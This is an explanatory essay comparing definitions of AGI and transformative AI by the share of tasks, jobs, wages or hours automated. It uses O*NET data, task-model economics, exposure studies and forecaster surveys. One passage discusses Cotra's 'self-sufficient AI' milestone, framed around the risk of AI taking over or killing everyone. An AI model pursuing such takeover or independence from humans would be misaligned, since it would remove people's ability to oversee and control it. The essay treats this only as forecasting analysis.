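# Defining AGI and Transformative AI by the Share of Tasks or the Share of Jobs Automated

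## What do these milestones mean by a task, a job and automation?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of work, and transformative AI means AI whose effect on society compares with that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many definitions of AGI refer to "economically valuable work", a phrase from OpenAI's charter. Companies have written such milestones into contracts and safety policies, and forecasters publish dates for them. People measure work by counting tasks, counting whole jobs, or looking at employment or economic growth, and the choice can change the date of a milestone by decades.

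Paralegals, for example, assist lawyers by researching cases and preparing documents. O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, a page from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, lists twelve tasks for them. The tasks include preparing affidavits, analysing statutes and decisions, filing pleadings with the court clerk, meeting clients and calling witnesses to testify.

Suppose a law firm employs ten paralegals and buys an AI system that can do eight of the twelve tasks in a paralegal's job well enough to use. The firm dismisses nobody, but two paralegals leave over the next year and it does not replace them. Automation at the firm could then be reported as 67 percent (the share of tasks AI can do), zero (the share of jobs in which AI does every task) or 20 percent (the fall in the number of paralegals).

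The real figures for paralegals are less clear. Fortune (2026), citing research by the AI company Anthropic, reported that AI could in theory cover most tasks in legal work, but that actual use was a fraction of that in most sectors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, counted 376,200 paralegal jobs in 2024 and projects 376,800 in 2034, though it adds that AI may reduce demand by making paralegals more efficient. Legal services as a whole employed about 1.237 million people in April 2026, some 20,800 more than a year before, according to Mehta (2026) in *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026*. But the recruitment firm Robert Half, citing the Bureau, put unemployment among paralegals at 3.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up from the 1.9 percent it gave for the same quarter of 2025. That rise does not show that AI put anyone out of work, but it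 is a reason not to claim that no paralegal has lost a job.

Hiring can also fall a long way without dismissals. The Bureau expects about 39,300 openings for paralegals a year, most of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. That is roughly a tenth of all paralegal jobs, so if employers stopped refilling posts, the occupation would shrink by close to that much each year without anyone losing their job.

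### Tasks, jobs and the O*NET list

A task is a unit of work with its own output, such as a drafted contract clause or an indexed set of exhibits. A job is the bundle of tasks that one worker does for a wage, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs. The bundles differ even within an occupation. A paralegal at a small law firm may follow a case from beginning to end, while one at a large firm may work on a single phase, such as preparing witnesses.

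Most estimates of how much US work AI could do start from the list of tasks in O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Its current release, 31.0, contains 18,838 task statements for 923 occupations, or about twenty per occupation. Workers or occupational experts rate the statements, and their ratings determine whether a task is "core" or "supplemental". According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, at least 67 percent of respondents must find a core task relevant, and its average importance rating must be at least 3.0. The samples can be small, and the published example, for survey researchers, has about 26 respondents.

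The statements also vary a good deal in scope. One of the paralegal's twelve covers preparing, editing or reviewing legislation, briefs, wills, contracts and several other kinds of document, while another covers only filing pleadings with the court clerk. A simple count gives them equal weight. The list changes over time as well. An earlier release had 18,797 statements, and the present one comes with 338 new or revised statements that O*NET proposes for future data collection. The share of tasks automated can therefore change a little without any change in AI.

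### The economists' task model

Economists who study automation also mostly analyze work in terms of tasks. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane classified tasks as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual, and argued that automation replaces people in routine tasks and complements them in the others. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed this idea into a formal model of production, as *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes.

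In the model, output comes from a range of tasks numbered from 0 to 1, and a threshold I marks how far technology has advanced. In the version in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), either a machine or a worker can do any task numbered below I, and only a worker can do the rest. For a task below I, if a worker produces one unit per hour and a machine produces A units at an hourly cost of r, the firm uses the machine when its cost per unit, r/A, is lower than the hourly wage w. As machines improve or get cheaper, firms give them more tasks.

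In a hypothetical example, a paralegal takes half an hour to draft a case chronology, which costs about $14.67 at the 2024 median wage of $29.33 an hour. If an AI system can draft it for $2 of computing and the paralegal needs ten minutes to check it, the cost falls to about $6.89 and the firm uses the AI. If checking takes the full half hour, the cost rises to $16.67 and the paralegal keeps doing the drafting, even though the AI's chronology is equally good in both cases.

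Workers and machines compete to do the same task, but they depend on each other when they do different tasks. *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), compares production to an assembly line, where welding the chassis is no substitute for installing the brakes. The review also points out a weakness that matters for dating milestones. The standard model compares the economy before and after a new technology but skips the transition, when displaced workers may be unemployed or lack the skills for the available work.

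A task can be automatable for years while people still do it. In the model, every task below the threshold is automatable, but *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) counts a task as automated only when producers use capital for it, which they do only where capital is the more productive choice.

The basic model contains no jobs. A firm buys hours of labour and spreads them over the tasks machines do not do. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which models a firm's choice between a human and an AI agent for a given task, also leaves out how tasks combine into jobs. A share of tasks therefore has an exact meaning in the theory, but a share of jobs requires further assumptions about how employers bundle tasks. In *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI*, Willems, Hotan and colleagues (2025) doubt that tasks are even separable. In one of their cases, the Dutch police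 introduced an algorithm to predict crime and then needed a new kind of employee to interpret its output for managers, work that a list of police tasks from the year before would not have included.

### Exposure, assistance and automation

Headlines about AI and work often treat four different claims as one.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | AI could speed up or perform the task | A language model could halve the time it takes to draft an affidavit |
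| Assistance | A worker uses AI and still does the task | A paralegal drafts with AI and corrects the result |
| Automation of a task | AI produces the output and no worker does that task | Software files the pleadings by itself |
| Automation of a job | AI does every task in the worker's bundle | The firm runs its cases with nobody in the paralegal's post |

Exposure is the weakest of these and the one researchers estimate most often. A widely used score comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could by itself at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if it would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation that scored 1 on every task could still need up to half its present hours. The paper's best-known result, that 80 percent of US workers hold jobs in which at least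 10 percent of tasks are exposed, does not mean that 80 percent of jobs are at risk.

Other researchers use the word more strictly. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) ask whether available technology, AI or otherwise, could credibly take over a non-trivial part of the labour in a task under the conditions of a particular country. They used a language model to judge this for 18,797 O*NET tasks in 124 countries. The exposed share of these same tasks ranged from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. The individual labels are a model's judgments and could be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Still, labels that varied by country predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of the 12 countries where the researchers compared the two.

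A task that a machine can do in principle is feasible to automate only if AI could do it at an acceptable cost, and adoption also requires that somebody use the AI. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to measure the gap between what AI could do and what people use it for by comparing Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores with records of Claude use. Its researchers counted a task as covered if it showed enough work-related use, giving automated use full weight and assistance half weight. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Authorising drug refills at a pharmacy has the top exposure score, yet the researchers never saw Claude do it. They suggest that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checking slow adoption.

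Both figures in that comparison are probably too low, because the theoretical scores reflect language models from early 2023 and the usage data leave out every competing product. The gap between them is a rough sign that adoption trails capability, but a poor basis for estimating by how much.

Automating a task does not necessarily reduce employment, because a firm may cut staff, take on more work or give people something else to do. The best US evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose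 by about 10 percent in the other three, leaving the exposed group 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace. This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, without a matching rise in departures.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this pattern without claiming to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found no drop in total job postings at firms or industries that had adopted more AI, although postings could still have fallen in particular occupations. Whatever its cause, the payroll pattern matches the imaginary law firm, where nobody loses a job but newcomers find fewer openings.

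### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasts of AGI add a question of timing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three stages:

- Capability existence: an AI system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- Operational deployment: widely used products or workflows include the ability, before any broad effect on society.
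- Societal transformation onset: AI begins to have a measurable, large-scale effect on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will arrive, while economists tend to forecast its effects, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. Such delays have happened before. When US factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, because software spreads through the internet almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help deploy itself.

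A milestone's stage (capability or deployment) and its unit (tasks or jobs) are separate choices. "AI can do 60 percent of listed tasks" is a claim about capability, counted in tasks. "Firms have handed 20 percent of tasks to AI" is about deployment, also counted in tasks. "AI could do everything a paralegal does" is about capability, but for a whole job. A definition of AGI that requires AI to do "most work" without specifying the stage or the unit could be read in any of these ways.

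The share of tasks AI can do and the share of jobs it can do can differ widely. Take an economy with ten equally large occupations of ten tasks each. If AI can do nine tasks in every occupation, it can do 90 percent of the tasks and none of the jobs. If it can do everything in six occupations and nothing in the other four, it can do 60 percent of both tasks and jobs. Someone who counts jobs would say the milestone had been reached only in the second case, even though AI can do 50 percent more tasks in the first. In the first case, the date of the milestone would then depend on how long it takes for AI to be able to do the tenth task. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median year for a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median year for the same chance of full automation of labour was 2116.

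## Which definitions of AGI and transformative AI count tasks, and which count jobs?

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't explain this wording further, even though OpenAI promises in it to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Readers have interpreted the definition as a count of tasks, a share of wages or a count of jobs, and several people have proposed replacements.

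### The charter's wording

An AI system that only assists a worker is not "highly autonomous". A system that runs a whole legal case but needs a lawyer to approve each filing is a less clear case. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) scored several types of AGI definition on how well a public body could apply them. The charter's definition got a middle mark on all five criteria, partly because it leaves the boundaries of supervision, quality, cost and time unclear.

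The word "systems" is plural, so thousands of specialised programs might together count as AGI. Counting them together can change the forecast date. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about when AI could do 90 percent of the tasks that people do for pay. The median answer for an even chance was 25 years if separate systems could share the tasks, and 32.5 years if one broadly capable system had to do them all.

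"Outperform" means doing better than people, while some other companies' definitions require only matching them. Google describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has described it as matching human performance at all tasks, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). The charter also doesn't specify which humans AI has to outperform. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), points out that beating a randomly chosen person is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists. The charter doesn't mention cost either. An AI system that drafted better contracts than a lawyer but cost ten times as much would outperform the lawyer, yet few firms would use it.

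"Economically valuable work" covers any work people will pay for, including roofing, nursing and cleaning, but many readers take the definition to mean office work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, drawing on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, attributes this to the difficulty of building machines that can handle objects. As that difficulty became obvious, AGI came to mean mastering cognitive tasks, and then doing whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

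The word "most" usually means more than half, but OpenAI has not specified the unit. In an economy with 60 clerks who earn $20 an hour and 40 specialists who earn $60, AI might outperform the clerks at tasks that fill 90 percent of their hours and the specialists at tasks that fill 20 percent of theirs. AI could then do 62 percent of the work by hours, 43 percent by wages and none of the jobs in full. If AI also mastered the clerks' remaining tasks, it could do 60 percent of the jobs but still only 47 percent of the work by wages. AI would therefore count as AGI in the first case if the unit is hours, only in the second if the unit is jobs, and in neither if the unit is wages.

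Published readings differ in the same way. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues use wording close to the charter's and interpret it as measurable task performance, without requiring AI to pursue goals by itself. Todd thinks that to meet OpenAI's definition, AI would have to be the preferred hire for almost any job. This is stricter than the charter's text, which says "most" rather than "almost any". But it fits "highly autonomous" better than a task count does, because an employee has to decide what to do next and get through the awkward tasks along with the easy ones. Todd sets the bar at the human level because he thinks AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool, whereas AI that can do almost everything a person can acts more like additional workers. However, a hiring test measures more than ability, because employers' preferences also depend on price, law and taste.

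The result also depends on whether "work" means a fixed list from some base year or a current list. On the forum LessWrong, ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, noted that more than half of people in England once worked in agriculture, and that it would make no sense to say farm machinery outperforms humans at most valuable work. ParrotRobot therefore wanted the definition to require that AI be able to do more than half of the work even after the economy has adjusted to it. Another user objected that someone in 1800 who applied this rule to farm machines would see the machines' tiny share of today's economy and conclude that they had hardly mattered. ParrotRobot answered that, with a fixed list, fifty years of ordinary software progress could automate half of today's tasks without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

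OpenAI has not settled whether to define AGI by tasks or by jobs. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. *Our principles*, by chief executive Sam Altman, repeated the company's mission in April 2026 without defining AGI. Scientific American reported that Altman had said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

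### Definitions that count tasks

Gruetzemacher and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that replaces humans for 50 percent or more of economically useful work. They count tasks because AI might do half of a lawyer's work without replacing the lawyer, which a count of jobs would miss. Their definition also covers collections of narrow systems, which could change society even if none of them is generally intelligent.

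In their survey, the expected timing depended heavily on the threshold. The median respondent expected an even chance that AI could do 50 percent of paid tasks in 10 years, 90 percent in 25 years and 99 percent in 50 years. The definition requires AI to replace people, but the survey covered only what would be feasible. The researchers also counted "unique tasks", so a task that millions of people do every day has the same weight as one that a few people do once a year.

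The foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set a higher bar for an essay contest on AI risk. It defined AGI roughly as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at about human cost or less. A cost condition makes sense if the concern is widespread use of AI across the economy, because AI that costs more than people would not spread. It also leaves more room for disagreement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, interpreted the cost limit as under $25 an hour. They also read the definition as requiring AI and robots to be in use on a large scale, although the definition's wording covers only what AI could learn to do.

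They put the chance of reaching this by 2043 at 0.4 percent, while the contest judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 percent. Their figure is the product of ten probabilities, so removing a condition shows roughly how much it lowers the result. Without the steps for cheap robots (60 percent) and for mass production of chips and power (46 percent), the result would be about 1.4 percent. Without the cost condition (16 percent), it would be 2.5 percent. No single condition explains the gap with the judges, but the price of AI lowers the estimate more than the inclusion of manual work does.

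Surveys of AI researchers use an even stricter milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. By contrast, METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI systems, counts only non-physical work. It defines AGI as AI that can take over the great majority of this work and do it as well as an expert, including complex projects that last for months. Such projects contain many smaller tasks and the decisions that connect them, so the definition is closer to a count of jobs than its wording suggests.

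### Definitions that count jobs

The same term can be defined by tasks or by jobs. Sarma and colleagues list a definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. That definition requires only that AI can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The recent surveys have a separate milestone for jobs, full automation of labour (FAOL), which requires every occupation to be fully automatable.

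Aguilera Briones describes a less demanding threshold, common in forecasting and risk work, which is met when AI could automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not anyone has used it to do so. Fixing the year keeps the list of roles from changing as the economy adapts. However, it is hard to establish that AI could fill a role before an employer has tried it.

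According to *Pathways to AGI*, Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, would declare transformative AI when AI can pass a hiring test for 50 percent of "money-weighted" jobs. Weighting jobs by pay makes the count better reflect their economic importance, but the jobs of a well-paid minority can then be enough to meet the threshold. In the example of the clerks and specialists, the 40 specialists earn two-thirds of all wages. AI that could do only their jobs would meet Mann's threshold, although the other 60 workers would be unaffected.

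Leopold Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" is an AI that an employer could hire for almost any remote job, including scientific research. Todd recommends this milestone to people who expect AI progress to come from growing revenue and computing power, because such an AI would earn a lot of revenue that could buy more computing power. The milestone could miss widespread automation, because firms might automate most office work with specialised tools and new procedures, without any single system that could replace an employee.

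Todd would rather replace the word AGI with a list of narrower milestones. Some concern the automation of AI research. Two concern work in general: AI that can do most economically important remote tasks at the cost of a skilled person or less, and AI that can do most economically important tasks, including those that need robots, more efficiently than people. These two settle the questions of physical work and cost that the charter leaves open. But applying "most economically important tasks" still requires listing the tasks and deciding how to weight them. Both milestones count tasks, although Todd reads OpenAI's definition in terms of jobs.

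### Definitions based on ability

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers have tried to separate general intelligence from the labour market by rating AI on generality and performance. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they credited OpenAI's definition with focusing on skills instead of processes, but objected that it omits some relevant criteria. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Competent AGI matches the median skilled adult at most tasks, Expert AGI the 90th percentile and Virtuoso AGI the 99th, while Superhuman AGI exceeds everyone. Physical ability increases a system's generality but is not required. The DeepMind researchers also do not require deployment, because legal, social and safety obstacles could delay the use of a system that is already capable enough.

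DeepMind's scheme does not include a list of tasks, so evaluators have to choose one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticise the scheme for treating generality as either narrow or general, and that they propose five degrees based on how many kinds of task an AI masters. DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), starts from a taxonomy of human cognition instead, arguing that existing tests neither cover the full breadth of cognition nor reliably compare AI with people.

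*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already taken a similar approach. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It divides this into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

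Hendrycks and colleagues left economic value out of their score because the iPhone generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. They also left out the specialised know-how that particular occupations require, and they caution that the score does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore score 100 percent and still be unable to do a paralegal's job without further training. A system that scored 90 percent overall but zero for long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, which would make it a poor employee. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

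François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it has not prepared for, rather than how well it performs known tasks. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzle competition, accordingly rejects the definition of AGI as automation of most economically valuable work. It argues that developers can train a system on one kind of work after another until it does most of them, without making it any better at learning something new.

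The objection is sound about intelligence, but someone who wants to know when AI will affect employment has little reason to care how it acquired its skills. As Aguilera Briones notes, the puzzles also had to be replaced after systems beat the first version by using more computing power, and scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Definitions based on effects

"Transformative AI" became a common term after Karnofsky (2016) used it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to explain Open Philanthropy's priorities. He compared its effects to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The term has the advantage of covering AI that excels at scientific research, for example, but cannot do most other jobs. His fuller definition also counts work, since one of several ways AI can qualify is by being able to perform tasks that in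 2016 accounted for the majority of full-time jobs or over half of world wages.

Open Philanthropy later found that most people misunderstood the term "transformative AI", possibly because of the popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four definitions of the term and found all of them ambiguous. Nuclear weapons transformed war, and electricity transformed daily life, but neither changed human welfare as sharply as the industrial revolution did. The paper proposed three levels of transformation to distinguish such cases. But it may take decades to establish how large a change has been, which makes transformative AI hard to use as a warning milestone.

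Economic thresholds are quicker to apply than counts of tasks or jobs. METR lists two: $100 billion in profits, which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly adopted, and world economic growth of 10 percent, which Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella has proposed. Profit is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to ability. A company could earn $100 billion from an excellent but limited product, or fail to earn it from a highly capable one because competitors drove down the price.

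Ajeya Cotra, who works on the risk that AI could take over the world, wants to replace AGI with a milestone that people cannot easily weaken. She proposed it in January 2026 in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, after the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI, a claim she disputed. Cotra (2026) asks when a set of AI systems, with the chips, factories, power supply and robots they need, could keep making copies of itself if every human died. AI that killed everyone before this point would also shut itself down, so the milestone is directly relevant to the danger she studies.

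The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still maintain the power stations, AI has not reached it, even if robots could do the maintenance. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own production as soon as they can. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years and a median estimate of fifty years, mainly because he doubts that anyone will soon build robots as dexterous, durable and easy to repair as the human body.

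Nobody can run Cotra's test, and she expects a period when a few people still do odd tasks and it is unclear how easily AI could replace them. She regards passing the test as a late milestone and suggests weaker ones, such as the number of people a given AI population would need. Lee thought it might need tens of millions, working in mines and forests and on telephone poles, while Cotra thought thousands plausible. The test also doesn't measure work in general, because AI could maintain its own supply chain without being able to teach a class or cut hair.

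The table compares the main definitions.

| Definition | What it counts | Threshold | Physical work | Cost condition | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear: tasks, wages or jobs | "Most" | Not excluded | None | Feasibility, by implication |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues' transformative AI | Paid tasks | 50 percent or more | Included | None | Adoption in the definition, feasibility in the survey |
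| Open Philanthropy's contest | Valuable tasks | Nearly all | Included | Roughly human cost or less | Feasibility, though some read it as adoption |
| HLMI in recent surveys | Tasks | Every task | Included | Cheaper than workers | Feasibility |
| METR's AGI | Non-physical work | Vast majority, at expert level | Excluded | None | Unclear |
| FAOL | Occupations | Every occupation | Included | Cheaper than workers | Feasibility |
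| Forecasters' 90 percent threshold | Economic roles in 2025 | Over 90 percent | Not excluded | None | Feasibility |
| Mann's transformative AI | Jobs weighted by pay | 50 percent | Not excluded | None | Feasibility |
| Drop-in remote worker | Remote jobs | Almost any | Excluded | None | Feasibility |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Tasks, mainly cognitive | Median skilled adult at most tasks | Not required | None | Feasibility |
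| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | Ten mental abilities | Well-educated adult in all ten | Excluded | None | Feasibility |
| ARC Prize's AGI | Learning of new skills | Human efficiency | Not required | None | Feasibility |
| Karnofsky's transformative AI | Change in society | At least that of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not required | None | Adoption |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI | AI's own supply chain | Everything needed to keep growing | Included | None | Adoption |

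### A world where only remote work is cheap to automate

Suppose that AI can do all remote work cheaply and as well as skilled people, but that robots remain too clumsy and expensive for manual work. Suppose also that 40 of every 100 workers have fully remote jobs at $50 an hour, while the other 60 earn $25 an hour and spend a third of their time on work that someone could do remotely. AI can then do 60 percent of work measured by hours, 71 percent measured by wages, and 40 percent of jobs. It meets the charter's definition by hours or by wages, but not by jobs, and it falls well short of Todd's "almost any job".

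The drop-in remote worker has arrived if one system can do the various jobs, and so has DeepMind's Competent AGI. METR's AGI has arrived too if most non-physical work can be done remotely, though much teaching and care cannot. Mann's threshold is met because the fully remote jobs account for 57 percent of pay. The 50 percent threshold of Gruetzemacher and colleagues is met when measured by hours, but only on their survey's terms, since employers might not yet have replaced anyone.

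The definitions that require AI to do all or nearly all work, including manual work, are not met. These include the contest's "nearly all" tasks, HLMI, FAOL, Replacement AI and the threshold of 90 percent of 2025 roles. Cotra's milestone is not met either, because people would still have to mine the quartz and repair the power lines.

The description of this world is not detailed enough to apply some definitions. If separate specialised systems do the work, none of them needs to have all ten of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test. Under ARC Prize's definition, it matters whether the AI learned its jobs quickly or only after enormous amounts of training on each one. Whether the change rivals the industrial revolution depends partly on how much science and production can speed up while people still do the manual work, although Karnofsky's condition of over half of wages would be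 met if pay in 2016 was distributed in the same way.

AI that meets the charter's definition might also stop meeting it later. On LessWrong, the user who disagreed with ParrotRobot worried about this case, in which remote work becomes almost free while human manual work stays valuable. Unless people bought far more remote work as it got cheaper, its share of spending would fall, and manual work could come to make up most of the economy. If the list of economically valuable work were kept current, AI would then no longer outperform humans at most of it, even though it could do everything it could do before.

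## How do the size and the weighting of tasks change the share automated?

A milestone such as "AI can do 50 percent of tasks" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the list of tasks and decides how much each one counts. This is true even for a single job.

Suppose a property manager works 40 hours a week and has ten tasks. AI can do seven of them: recording rent payments, sending reminders, answering routine emails, booking repairs, updating adverts, filing invoices and drafting leases. These take her 12 hours a week. She spends the other 28 hours inspecting flats, meeting tenants and negotiating with builders, which AI can't do. AI can therefore do 70 percent of her tasks by count but only 30 percent by hours, so whether her job passes a 50 percent milestone depends on how the tasks are weighted.

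Now her employer rewrites the job description and combines six of the automated tasks into one line, "handle routine records and messages". Lease drafting keeps its own line. AI can now do two of the five tasks, or 40 percent, although neither the AI nor the work has changed. The share by hours is still 30 percent. The table shows this version of the list and two others, counting a line as automated only if AI can do everything in it.

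| List | Lines | Lines AI can do | Share by count | Share by hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten tasks | 10 | 7 | 70% | 30% |
| Six automated tasks merged | 5 | 2 | 40% | 30% |
| Three human tasks merged | 8 | 7 | 88% | 30% |
| All ten tasks merged | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Weighting by hours removes the effect of merging tasks only when AI can do all of the merged tasks or none of them. If AI can do only some of them, the whole line counts as human work, which is why the bottom row shows zero. The bottom row also gives the share of jobs automated, which is the share of tasks automated on a list with one line per job. Under a looser rule that counted a line as soon as AI could do a useful part of it, the bottom row would show 100 percent.

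Weighting by wages can give another answer. The manager earns the same hourly wage whatever she is doing, so within her job the share of wages equals the share of hours. But her employer could value each task at what it would cost to hire someone to do only that. If clerical help costs $20 an hour and a good inspector or negotiator costs $40, the automated tasks are worth $240 a week and the others $1,120. AI can then do about 18 percent of her work by value.

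Weighting tasks by hours is the right way to estimate how much working time AI could free, and weighting them by wages is the right way to estimate how much of total pay it could replace. Both methods need figures from a base year, because a task that nobody does any more takes up no hours. An unweighted count of tasks measures neither, but it is the easiest to produce. O*NET records how important a task is and how often workers do it, but not how many hours it takes.

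### Coarser and finer lists

Some researchers use coarser or finer units than O*NET's task statements. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) divided 923 occupations into 2,087 of O*NET's "detailed work activities", such as examining crime scenes to obtain evidence. They chose activities, which they describe as atomic, because a task like "maintain network security" combines several different actions. But O*NET lists about nine tasks for every activity, so activities are usually broader than tasks.

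Part of the reason is that one activity can occur in many occupations, while a task statement belongs to only one. An activity has a single score wherever it occurs, even if a mistake would matter much more in one job than in another. A plain count of activities would also give an activity found in fifty occupations the same weight as one found in a single occupation.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) instead assumes that work consists of "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than O*NET's. One of O*NET's tasks for economists is to teach the theories, principles and methods of economics. Korinek and Suh split this into recalling theories, preparing slides, formulating lectures, understanding students' questions, setting and grading problem sets, reading students' faces, and other tasks. If AI could do all of these except read faces, it could do most of the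 atomistic tasks but, on a strict count, not the O*NET task.

They also assume that atomistic tasks never change, even though jobs do. Prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI systems) was a new kind of work, but it consists of old steps such as deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A list of such steps would never need new entries, while O*NET has to revise its task statements from time to time. The weights would still change, because new jobs alter how much time people spend on each step.

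Korinek and Suh rank atomistic tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and they assume a distribution of tasks across levels of difficulty instead of compiling a list. Machines can do the tasks below a threshold of difficulty, which rises as computers improve, and the share of tasks below it is the share automated. If there is a most difficult task that people can do, the threshold eventually passes it and the share reaches 100 percent. If difficulty has no upper limit, the share keeps rising but never reaches 100 percent. In their model, the date at which AI can do all tasks therefore depends on the shape of a distribution that they do not measure.

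### Estimates of exposure

In *GPTs are GPTs*, 80 percent of US workers have at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed. Imas notes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that, with the same scores, the share falls to about 19 percent when the threshold is half of their tasks.

In an occupation with twenty tasks, two exposed tasks are enough to put a worker among the 80 percent. If all twenty took equally long and AI halved the time for those two, the worker would save 5 percent of her hours. Imas adds that averaging scores across a job assumes its tasks are separable, meaning that automating one has no effect on how well the worker does the others. That assumption is doubtful for most jobs, which is one reason a job can continue to exist after many of its tasks are automated.

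Garg and colleagues estimated that the share of tasks exposed ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. These shares count each task on an American list equally, so the figure for South Sudan is not the exposed share of the work people there actually do. Exposure also depends on local conditions. In low-income countries, 43.2 percent of the tasks would count as exposed under US conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries.

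These figures cover all technology, so they overstate what AI alone could do. AI plays a material part in about 35 percent of the exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70 percent in the richest. Software that follows fixed rules accounts for over half of exposed tasks in low-income countries.

Gao and Huang use a stricter measure, which accounts for the harm a failure could cause as well as how well AI could do each activity. They had four language models rate both. An activity's automation score cannot exceed 0.3 if a failure could bring serious litigation, and it is zero if a failure could injure or kill someone. An activity with the highest feasibility score can therefore still add nothing to the share automated.

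The models' ratings of 100 activities agreed closely with those of 31 experts on feasibility (rank correlation 0.88), but less closely on risk (0.53 for specialists in management and risk, 0.57 for technologists). The risk ratings are therefore the less reliable part of the index, even though they can cancel out the feasibility ratings.

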